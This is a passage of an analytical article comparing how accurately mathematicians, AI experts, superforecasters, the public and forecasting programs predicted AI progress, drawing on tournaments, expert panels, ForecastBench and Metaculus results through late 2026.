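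Only Tao's remark about the near term comes close to a prediction. If "near term" includes the next 14 months, he was too pessimistic about AI working alone, since it could solve 40 percent of the benchmark by then. But the benchmark includes problems easier than the research-level ones he had reviewed.

Some mathematicians did give dates when Epoch AI interviewed them around the time of the launch. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years, around 2034. He discounted colleagues' claims that AI would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him the same about computers and chess. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. He wanted a long period of collaboration between people and AI first, though he allowed that huge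 investment might fully automate research within a decade.

The period Tao's forecast covers ends in late 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's claims may be evidence against his forecast, depending on how much the company's staff guided the work and whether "research" includes choosing the problems. Borcherds's date hasn't arrived yet either. It is 20 years earlier than the surveyed AI researchers' date for solving a single famous problem, although Borcherds was forecasting something that sounds considerably harder, that machines would overtake mathematicians at research in general.

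These interviews therefore don't support the idea that mathematicians made worse forecasts than AI researchers. They also don't show that mathematicians made better ones, because Epoch AI spoke to only three Fields medallists and an Olympiad expert, who may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The president of the Clay Institute was much more sceptical. In June 2025 he said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the prize problems. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, it will have proved him wrong within 15 months of that statement.

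Other remarks by mathematicians describe only what AI could do at the time, though they can look like failed forecasts. In February 2026 Lauren Williams of Harvard said that AI was not so good at creative leaps, "at least at the moment", and warned that its abilities were improving all the time (Harvard Gazette, 2026). In March Tao said in a talk published by OpenAI that he had not yet found AI useful at the deepest level of solving a problem. OpenAI's announcement six months later doesn't prove either of them wrong about the tools they had tried.

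Mathematicians are also needed to judge what AI has achieved. It has solved several problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asks whether they were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Specialists can answer such questions much better than forecasters can. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls predicting in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have failed within months, after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, but the forecaster looked more closely and found the outcome more ambiguous.

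## Superforecasters and AI experts on the same questions

Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the mathematics questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament also included questions about climate technology, weapons and other kinds of AI progress, so the two groups can be compared more broadly. Since 2025 the institute has asked superforecasters, experts and the public many more questions about AI, and a few of their forecasts can now be checked.

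### Why people trust superforecasters

Much of the distrust of expert forecasts goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he spent about two decades collecting forecasts from nearly 300 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did little better on their own subject than experts from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

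These results show that knowing a lot about politics doesn't make someone good at predicting it, but not that anyone else is better. Evidence that some people are better comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers helped run. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2 percent, called them superforecasters and had them work in teams. If they had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average the next year, but most of them stayed well above it.

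Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is strong evidence of skill, but the study compared superforecasters with other volunteers, not with experts.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, claims that its forecasts were over 30 percent more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This claim is probably the best-known evidence that superforecasters beat experts.

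### Two ways of combining forecasts

This comparison is flawed because the two sides combined their members' forecasts differently. The analysts traded on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The Good Judgment Project asked each person for a probability and combined the answers with a formula that gave more weight to people with good forecasting records and then moved the result further from 50 percent.

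The last step can make a big difference. Suppose three people think an event has a 60, 70 and 80 percent chance. Their average is 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. But if each person has different evidence that the event will happen, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than the average. One possible correction is to square the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02, although nobody in the group has become a better forecaster. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.71, so the correction helps only when the average is too cautious.

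A market, however, needs enough active traders to move the price when news arrives. If analysts had little time or reason to trade, the price may have reflected their knowledge poorly. The 30 percent difference may therefore come partly from comparing a good formula with a market that was slow to react, as well as from differences between the two groups of people. The Good Judgment Project also ran its own prediction markets, which seem to have been about as accurate as the analysts' market.

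The volunteers' results are still impressive. They relied on public information and at least kept up with professionals who could read secret reports, and the best volunteers were consistently better than the rest. But the comparison doesn't show that superforecasters are 30 percent better than experts, and it covered questions about world affairs, where Tetlock had already found that expertise was of limited use. Testing superforecasters against AI experts requires both groups to answer the same questions in the same way.

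### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about its AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, in a similar post, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

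The participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth the participants read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts throughout.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share good arguments. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they also asked participants to predict each other's answers to questions about the distant future.

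Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters mostly did not come to agree, despite the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to. Hadshar found that disagreement was greatest about AI. After four months, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, and the median expert gave 45.5 percent. Superforecasters expected a system able to pass a long Turing test and three other tests to arrive in 2060, while experts expected it in 2046.

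Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and just five of the experts specialised in AI. The gap between the groups also depended on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined roughly as AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour. The superforecasters' median was 13 percent and the specialists' was 20 percent, a gap of only seven percentage points. Both medians are lower than the same groups' figures for 2050 on the Bostrom question, even though the date is 20 years later.

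The teams' written explanations suggest why months of discussion changed so little. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they extended very recent trends or took "the long view". Those who expected AI soon pointed to the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others replied that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and that many had failed. Both sides could accept these facts but disagreed about which mattered more, and further facts of the same kind were unlikely to settle that.

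### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores were spread. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and chance could easily explain the difference. Members of the public, mostly well educated, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants.

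Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. This strengthens the objection to the comparison with the analysts, because a team that combined its forecasts well could easily beat an equally skilled team that didn't.

But two very crude methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. Even the combined forecast did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many of the questions suited such methods because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

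Language models improved quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, superforecasters had given the eventual result a probability of 7.2 percent and experts 25 percent. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, the figures were 20.1 and 43.5 percent. Across these two benchmarks and the two mathematics questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

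The experts might simply have understood AI better. But the climate questions suggest another explanation, because there the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and it made them less accurate:

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

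Experts in any field may tend to expect rapid progress in it. If so, their forecasts will look better when progress speeds up than when it stalls. Two technologies are too few to establish this tendency, but they show why a good result on AI questions doesn't mean experts are better forecasters of technology in general.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions each month. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had taken part enthusiastically in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

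The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This suggests that it makes little difference whether one asks an economist or a computer scientist. It doesn't contradict the finding that Anthropic's own staff expect unusually fast progress, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading companies.

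Individual experts, by contrast, disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Consulting a single expert is therefore a considerable risk, whatever the expert's profession.

Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69 percent of the forecasts in the first three rounds. They predicted less progress than the experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71 percent. The order of the groups varied by question. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would make 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public said 12 percent and superforecasters 8. Superforecasters predicted that drugs discovered by AI would account for 45 percent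 of sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts said 25 percent and the public 15.

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario, which the institute initially reported as a 23 percent chance of that scenario by 2030. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that every panelist would call it rapid. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its account after the blogger titotal explained the problem.

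### Coding, longer tasks and revenue

The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 looked too low well before then. Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would solve 23 percent of the difficult competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in each of the three groups. By the end of 2025, AI was already solving 53 percent.

Another question used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. An 80 percent horizon of two hours means that AI succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a person two hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the forecasts from a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the horizon stood at an hour and a half:

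| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That passed the public's forecast for December and came close to the other two. Even if the horizon then doubled only once a year, it would pass 3.5 hours in about two months. On this question, unlike the tournament's AI questions, there is no sign that superforecasters were slower than experts to expect progress.

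The experts' two answers are also odd in combination, because as a group they seem to have expected the recent trend to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow abruptly. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within little more than eight months, but allowed at least three years for the increase from 3.4 to eight hours, which is also about 1.2 doublings. The superforecasters allowed one to two years for that second increase. The middle answers to the two questions may have come from different experts.

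Revenue is a useful check because nobody can raise it by training a model on test questions. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the latest month's revenue times twelve) to be $90 billion at the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by December, which he now thinks may be too high.

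Most panelists also expected virtually no change in the share of work people use AI for, which was an estimated 4.1 percent in November 2024. They predicted about 4 percent for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

### Close together on AGI

In the same spring 2026 round, the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful desk work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

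The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although people often quote that year as the experts' date for even odds. The conditional probability rises to 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8).

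In 2022 superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. The definitions and many of the people were different, so this doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind. It is also too early to tell which group's dates are more accurate.

The institute asked another question in both 2025 and 2026, so the answers can be compared over time. It asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at seven and electricity at eight. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's answers barely changed. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at changing their minds when evidence arrives, but although their average rose about twice as much as the experts',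 that doesn't show that it rose by the right amount.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd ranked the groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months. He put the heads of AI companies first, since they had been only a little too optimistic, then AI experts, who had underestimated progress, and last superforecasters and the public, who had underestimated it most. He rated his own forecasts better than most people's, though they had also underestimated progress. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low.

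There is good evidence of a gap between experts and the public, in both the tournament's scores and the panel's forecasts. The evidence that superforecasters are close to the public is weaker. They did clearly worse than experts on the tournament's four AI questions, but most of their forecasts in the panel were indistinguishable from the experts', and they were slightly closer than experts on METR's time horizon.

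The four tournament questions also provide less evidence than they seem to. On each, experts gave the outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did, but all four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. Whether a forecaster foresaw that improvement could have determined how well they did on all four. Multiplying the ratios as if the questions were unrelated would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but if the four amount to one question, the evidence favours them by only about two and a half to one.

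The same is true of the benchmarks Todd discusses. A better model solves more mathematics problems, writes better code, completes longer tasks and attracts more customers. The 18 months he covers were also a single period of fast progress, so the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress were bound to do well. If progress had stalled, the ranking could easily have been reversed.

Todd also made some of the forecasts he was judging, and he chose which ones to discuss. But he reports his own failures, including an overestimate, and most of the outcomes come from published measurements, so his selection needs checking more than his figures do.

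Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in a separate survey were close to the outcome on most benchmarks. The respondents expected AI to score 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best score was 72.6 percent. The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong, at least for benchmarks in 2025.

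Benchmarks may also have been the wrong thing to forecast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He writes that the length of task AI could complete with 80 percent success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. A sceptic who forecast low benchmark results may therefore have judged AI's usefulness better than the scores imply. Todd himself notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. Rising revenue is evidence against the sceptics, but customers can find a tool worth buying long before it can do a whole job.

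### When a trend steepens

Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. If a government has survived 19 of the last 20 votes of confidence, a forecaster might start at 95 percent for the next one and adjust for anything unusual. This works well when the future resembles the past, as it did for most of the tournament's questions.

It works less well just after a trend has steepened, because most of the record then comes from the slower period. Todd says this was a big reason for his errors. In early 2025 he could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but not whether the faster pace would continue, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one.

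Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every eight months and has lately doubled every four. Over the next 16 months it will grow fourfold at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one. A forecaster who splits the difference will predict three doublings, or eightfold growth. If the new rate lasts, that forecast will be too low by a factor of two after 16 months and by a factor of four after 32. If the old rate returns, it will be too high by the same factors. Splitting the difference is still reasonable for someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely.

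Base rates also don't have to favour slow progress. The participants who took the long view in 2022 relied on 75 years of failed predictions about AI. Another team noted that AI research had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, and using that as the base rate would have led to earlier dates. The weakness was in the choice of past cases, and someone who knows the field can better judge which ones still apply.

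Defenders of superforecasters can reply that one surprising period does not overturn a long record. Most trends that steepen may soon flatten again. If only one in four continues, a forecaster who always gives continuation a 25 percent chance will have an average Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better), while one who always gives it 75 percent will average about 0.44. But when a trend does continue, the second forecaster will look much better, scoring 0.06 against 0.56. Judging forecasters only on AI since 2024 is like scoring them only on the trends that continued.

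The reply is persuasive, but most of the long record concerns politics and economics, not a technology changing as quickly as AI. Accuracy in the tournament also doesn't show who is right about the more distant future. The institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the AI specialists 9 percent. If he has said so, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one. It would take about 26 such results in the superforecasters' favour, all on unrelated questions, to offset one nine-to-one result for the specialists.

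## When forecasters were asked about forecasting

When the question is how soon machines will match people at forecasting, the forecasting specialists are the practitioners. If the argument against asking Go professionals holds for every occupation, it should hold for forecasters too. But forecasters had two advantages over the Go players: their skill is making predictions, and since 2024 two organisations have regularly measured how far programs were behind them.

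### How people and programs compete

Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions for its benchmark, ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a computer generates half of them, called dataset questions, from published data. One example is whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Both halves count equally. Because the events haven't happened yet, no system can have learned the answers in training.

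The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer systems have answered different ones. The institute therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty, penalizing poor forecasts less on hard questions and giving good forecasts less credit on easy ones. GPT-4.5, for example, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two can be compared only indirectly, through other models.

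Metaculus compares people and programs on the same questions at the same time. Developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, in a tournament, and ten "Pro Forecasters" handpicked by Metaculus answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and the Pros on 99 of those. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined those bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median. It combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

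On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

score = 100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60 percent and the Pros 75, the score is 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

### Predictions of when programs would catch up

Some builders claimed success too early. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their program on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. But according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the program beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts, and it may have found articles written after the events. The result also did not hold up on another set of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*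 (2025) adds that a program may find human forecasts online and copy them, in which case matching people proves little about its own forecasting ability.

Predictions of when machines would truly match the best forecasters varied widely. Bastani and colleagues took two from a podcast. Toby Shevlane of Mantic, which builds forecasting programs, gave his in an interview for Robert de Neufville's newsletter *Telling the Future*. Metaculus (2026) published its own projection. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports predictions from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark.

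| Published | Forecaster | Position | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nate Silver | election forecaster | 10 to 15 years |
| 2025 | Tyler Cowen | economist | 1 to 2 years |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | trend extrapolation | November 2026 |
| November 2025 | Toby Shevlane | builder | too close to call in "a few months" |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | trend extrapolation | mid-2027 |
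| February 2026 | Panel's superforecasters | practitioners | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Panel's experts | mostly AI and economics | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Panel's members of the public | – | 2033 |

The institute based its projection on how quickly the best models were improving. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had 0.101. The superforecasters had 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the remaining gap of 0.020 would take about 1.25 years to close. A straight line through the scores of the successive best models reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

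Separate trend lines for dataset and market questions reached parity sooner, in June and March 2026 respectively. The overall date was probably later because no single model was best at both. The market trend was also less impressive than it looked, because models on the main leaderboard are given the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, matching the market's figure exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

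Metaculus projected a later date partly because it extrapolated the scores of simple bots that all use the same prompt. Developers who add their own research tools and combine several models can do considerably better.

Some superforecasters on the panel thought the last stretch would be the slowest, and one called it "brutally hard". Others expected AI to beat the benchmark early but thought this would mean little, because the human score was frozen in 2024 and one of the many systems tried would eventually pass it by luck. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" and that people would keep an advantage where data are sparse.

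### How de Neufville changed his mind

De Neufville, himself a forecaster, concluded in October 2024 that AI could not yet compete. In "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", published in July 2025, he wrote that the best models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions".

In August 2026, de Neufville looked back on that article in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He wrote that he had suspected language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing their own insights near the frontier of knowledge.

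De Neufville's claim was about the present, and it was correct. In the Metaculus tournament for the second quarter of 2025, the Pros beat the bots by the widest margin so far. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 questions. They appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. De Neufville didn't say when this would change, though anyone who accepted his reason would probably have expected it to take a long time.

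A year later he thought the programs were close. AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, so he dropped his objection about insight. Language models still lacked the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience, but he now thought forecasting depended less on it. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a program could do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a program had read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian electoral board's files, and for another it had followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

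He still saw faults in the programs, which couldn't open some web pages, sometimes misapplied probability, and could be overconfident in their reasoning. He thought people had many of the same problems.

De Neufville had been working with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting programs, so he had a reason to think well of such programs. He had also watched one at work, much as Fan Hui had with AlphaGo. It's unclear from his account which of these did more to change his mind, but the test results moved in the same direction as his opinion.

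### The results by December 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. By the autumn, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised systems, 62.8 for the public and a little over 61 for ordinary language models. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50.

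The Metaculus results are better evidence, since both sides answered the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest on 1 December:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

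On yes-or-no questions alone, the score was −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 14 percent less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to about 2.5 percent. In the two 2026 tournaments the difference between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance. That doesn't prove they were equal, since the spring result is compatible with any score from −4.9 to +2.4.

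Individual Pros still had an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Shevlane's forecast came true for the bots as a team within about six months, though Mantic's own bot finished behind all ten Pros that spring.

Programs also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Preseen's program came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August programs held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer contest. These placings are harder to interpret because many entrants answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, but it was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

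### What the tests leave out

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the July announcement, saying that the superforecasters had stopped competing two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in objecting, but the institute also concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Even then, it will be hard to arrange a contest between people and machines, because top forecasters already use AI for research, according to de Neufville.

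A tie between machines and people on market questions may also be weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 527 human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but copying the price would have scored about as well as either.

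A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a new policy would affect crime. The answer is often more useful to a government than a plain forecast. When the institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A year later, according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters, though they were waiting for a better test.

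The boldest claims come from companies. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his program had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said his was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believed them, but he cites no independent audit, and founders whose programs lost money had less reason to mention it. Even an audited profit wouldn't show whether the programs match superforecasters, because a program can also make money by reacting quickly to news.

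### Whether skill helped

If "matching" means that the tests show no clear difference between the two sides, it happened in the first half of 2026 or soon after. By that standard, Cowen was right, the institute's line was only a few months late, and Silver was wrong by about a decade, at least for the kinds of question in the tests. If "matching" means that a program must score higher than the superforecasters on ForecastBench as a whole, it had not happened by the autumn, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 could still prove right.

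Some skilled forecasters were still wrong. Silver is an experienced forecaster, and his date was the furthest out in the table. De Neufville made a mistake like Levy's about Go. He was right about what the programs lacked, but they improved without acquiring much of it.

As a group, though, the superforecasters expected to lose their lead two years sooner than the panel's experts did and five years sooner than the public did. The argument about Go players predicts the opposite, since pride or fear for their income would have pushed their date later. They may have done better than the other groups because they are good at forecasting, or because they had followed the benchmark more closely. Even so, their median was more than a year later than the line the institute had published four months before, and the line was probably more accurate.

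Extending a trend line was not a safe method either. In mid-2025, the four Metaculus results suggested that the bots were falling further behind, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have concluded that the bots would never catch up. But each result came from about a hundred questions or fewer, so much of the apparent decline may have been chance. ForecastBench's steadier trend came from far more questions, which was a reason to prefer it at the time.

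Expecting the same from other professions would be risky, because forecasters are used to being scored and changing their minds, and they had a public measure of the machines' progress. Radiologists have no comparable measure for their whole job. The tests also cover only part of a forecaster's work. Clients need someone to decide which questions to ask and to explain the answers, so a program can match the best forecasters on yes-or-no questions and still be unable to replace them.

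Anyone can now also get a timeline forecast from an AI system in minutes. Nobody has tested these systems properly on such questions, because most of the dates they forecast are years away. Early results are poor. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, the AI forecasters made the same mistake as the human ones. The institute's experts also said that asking an AI system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what that progress would lead to.
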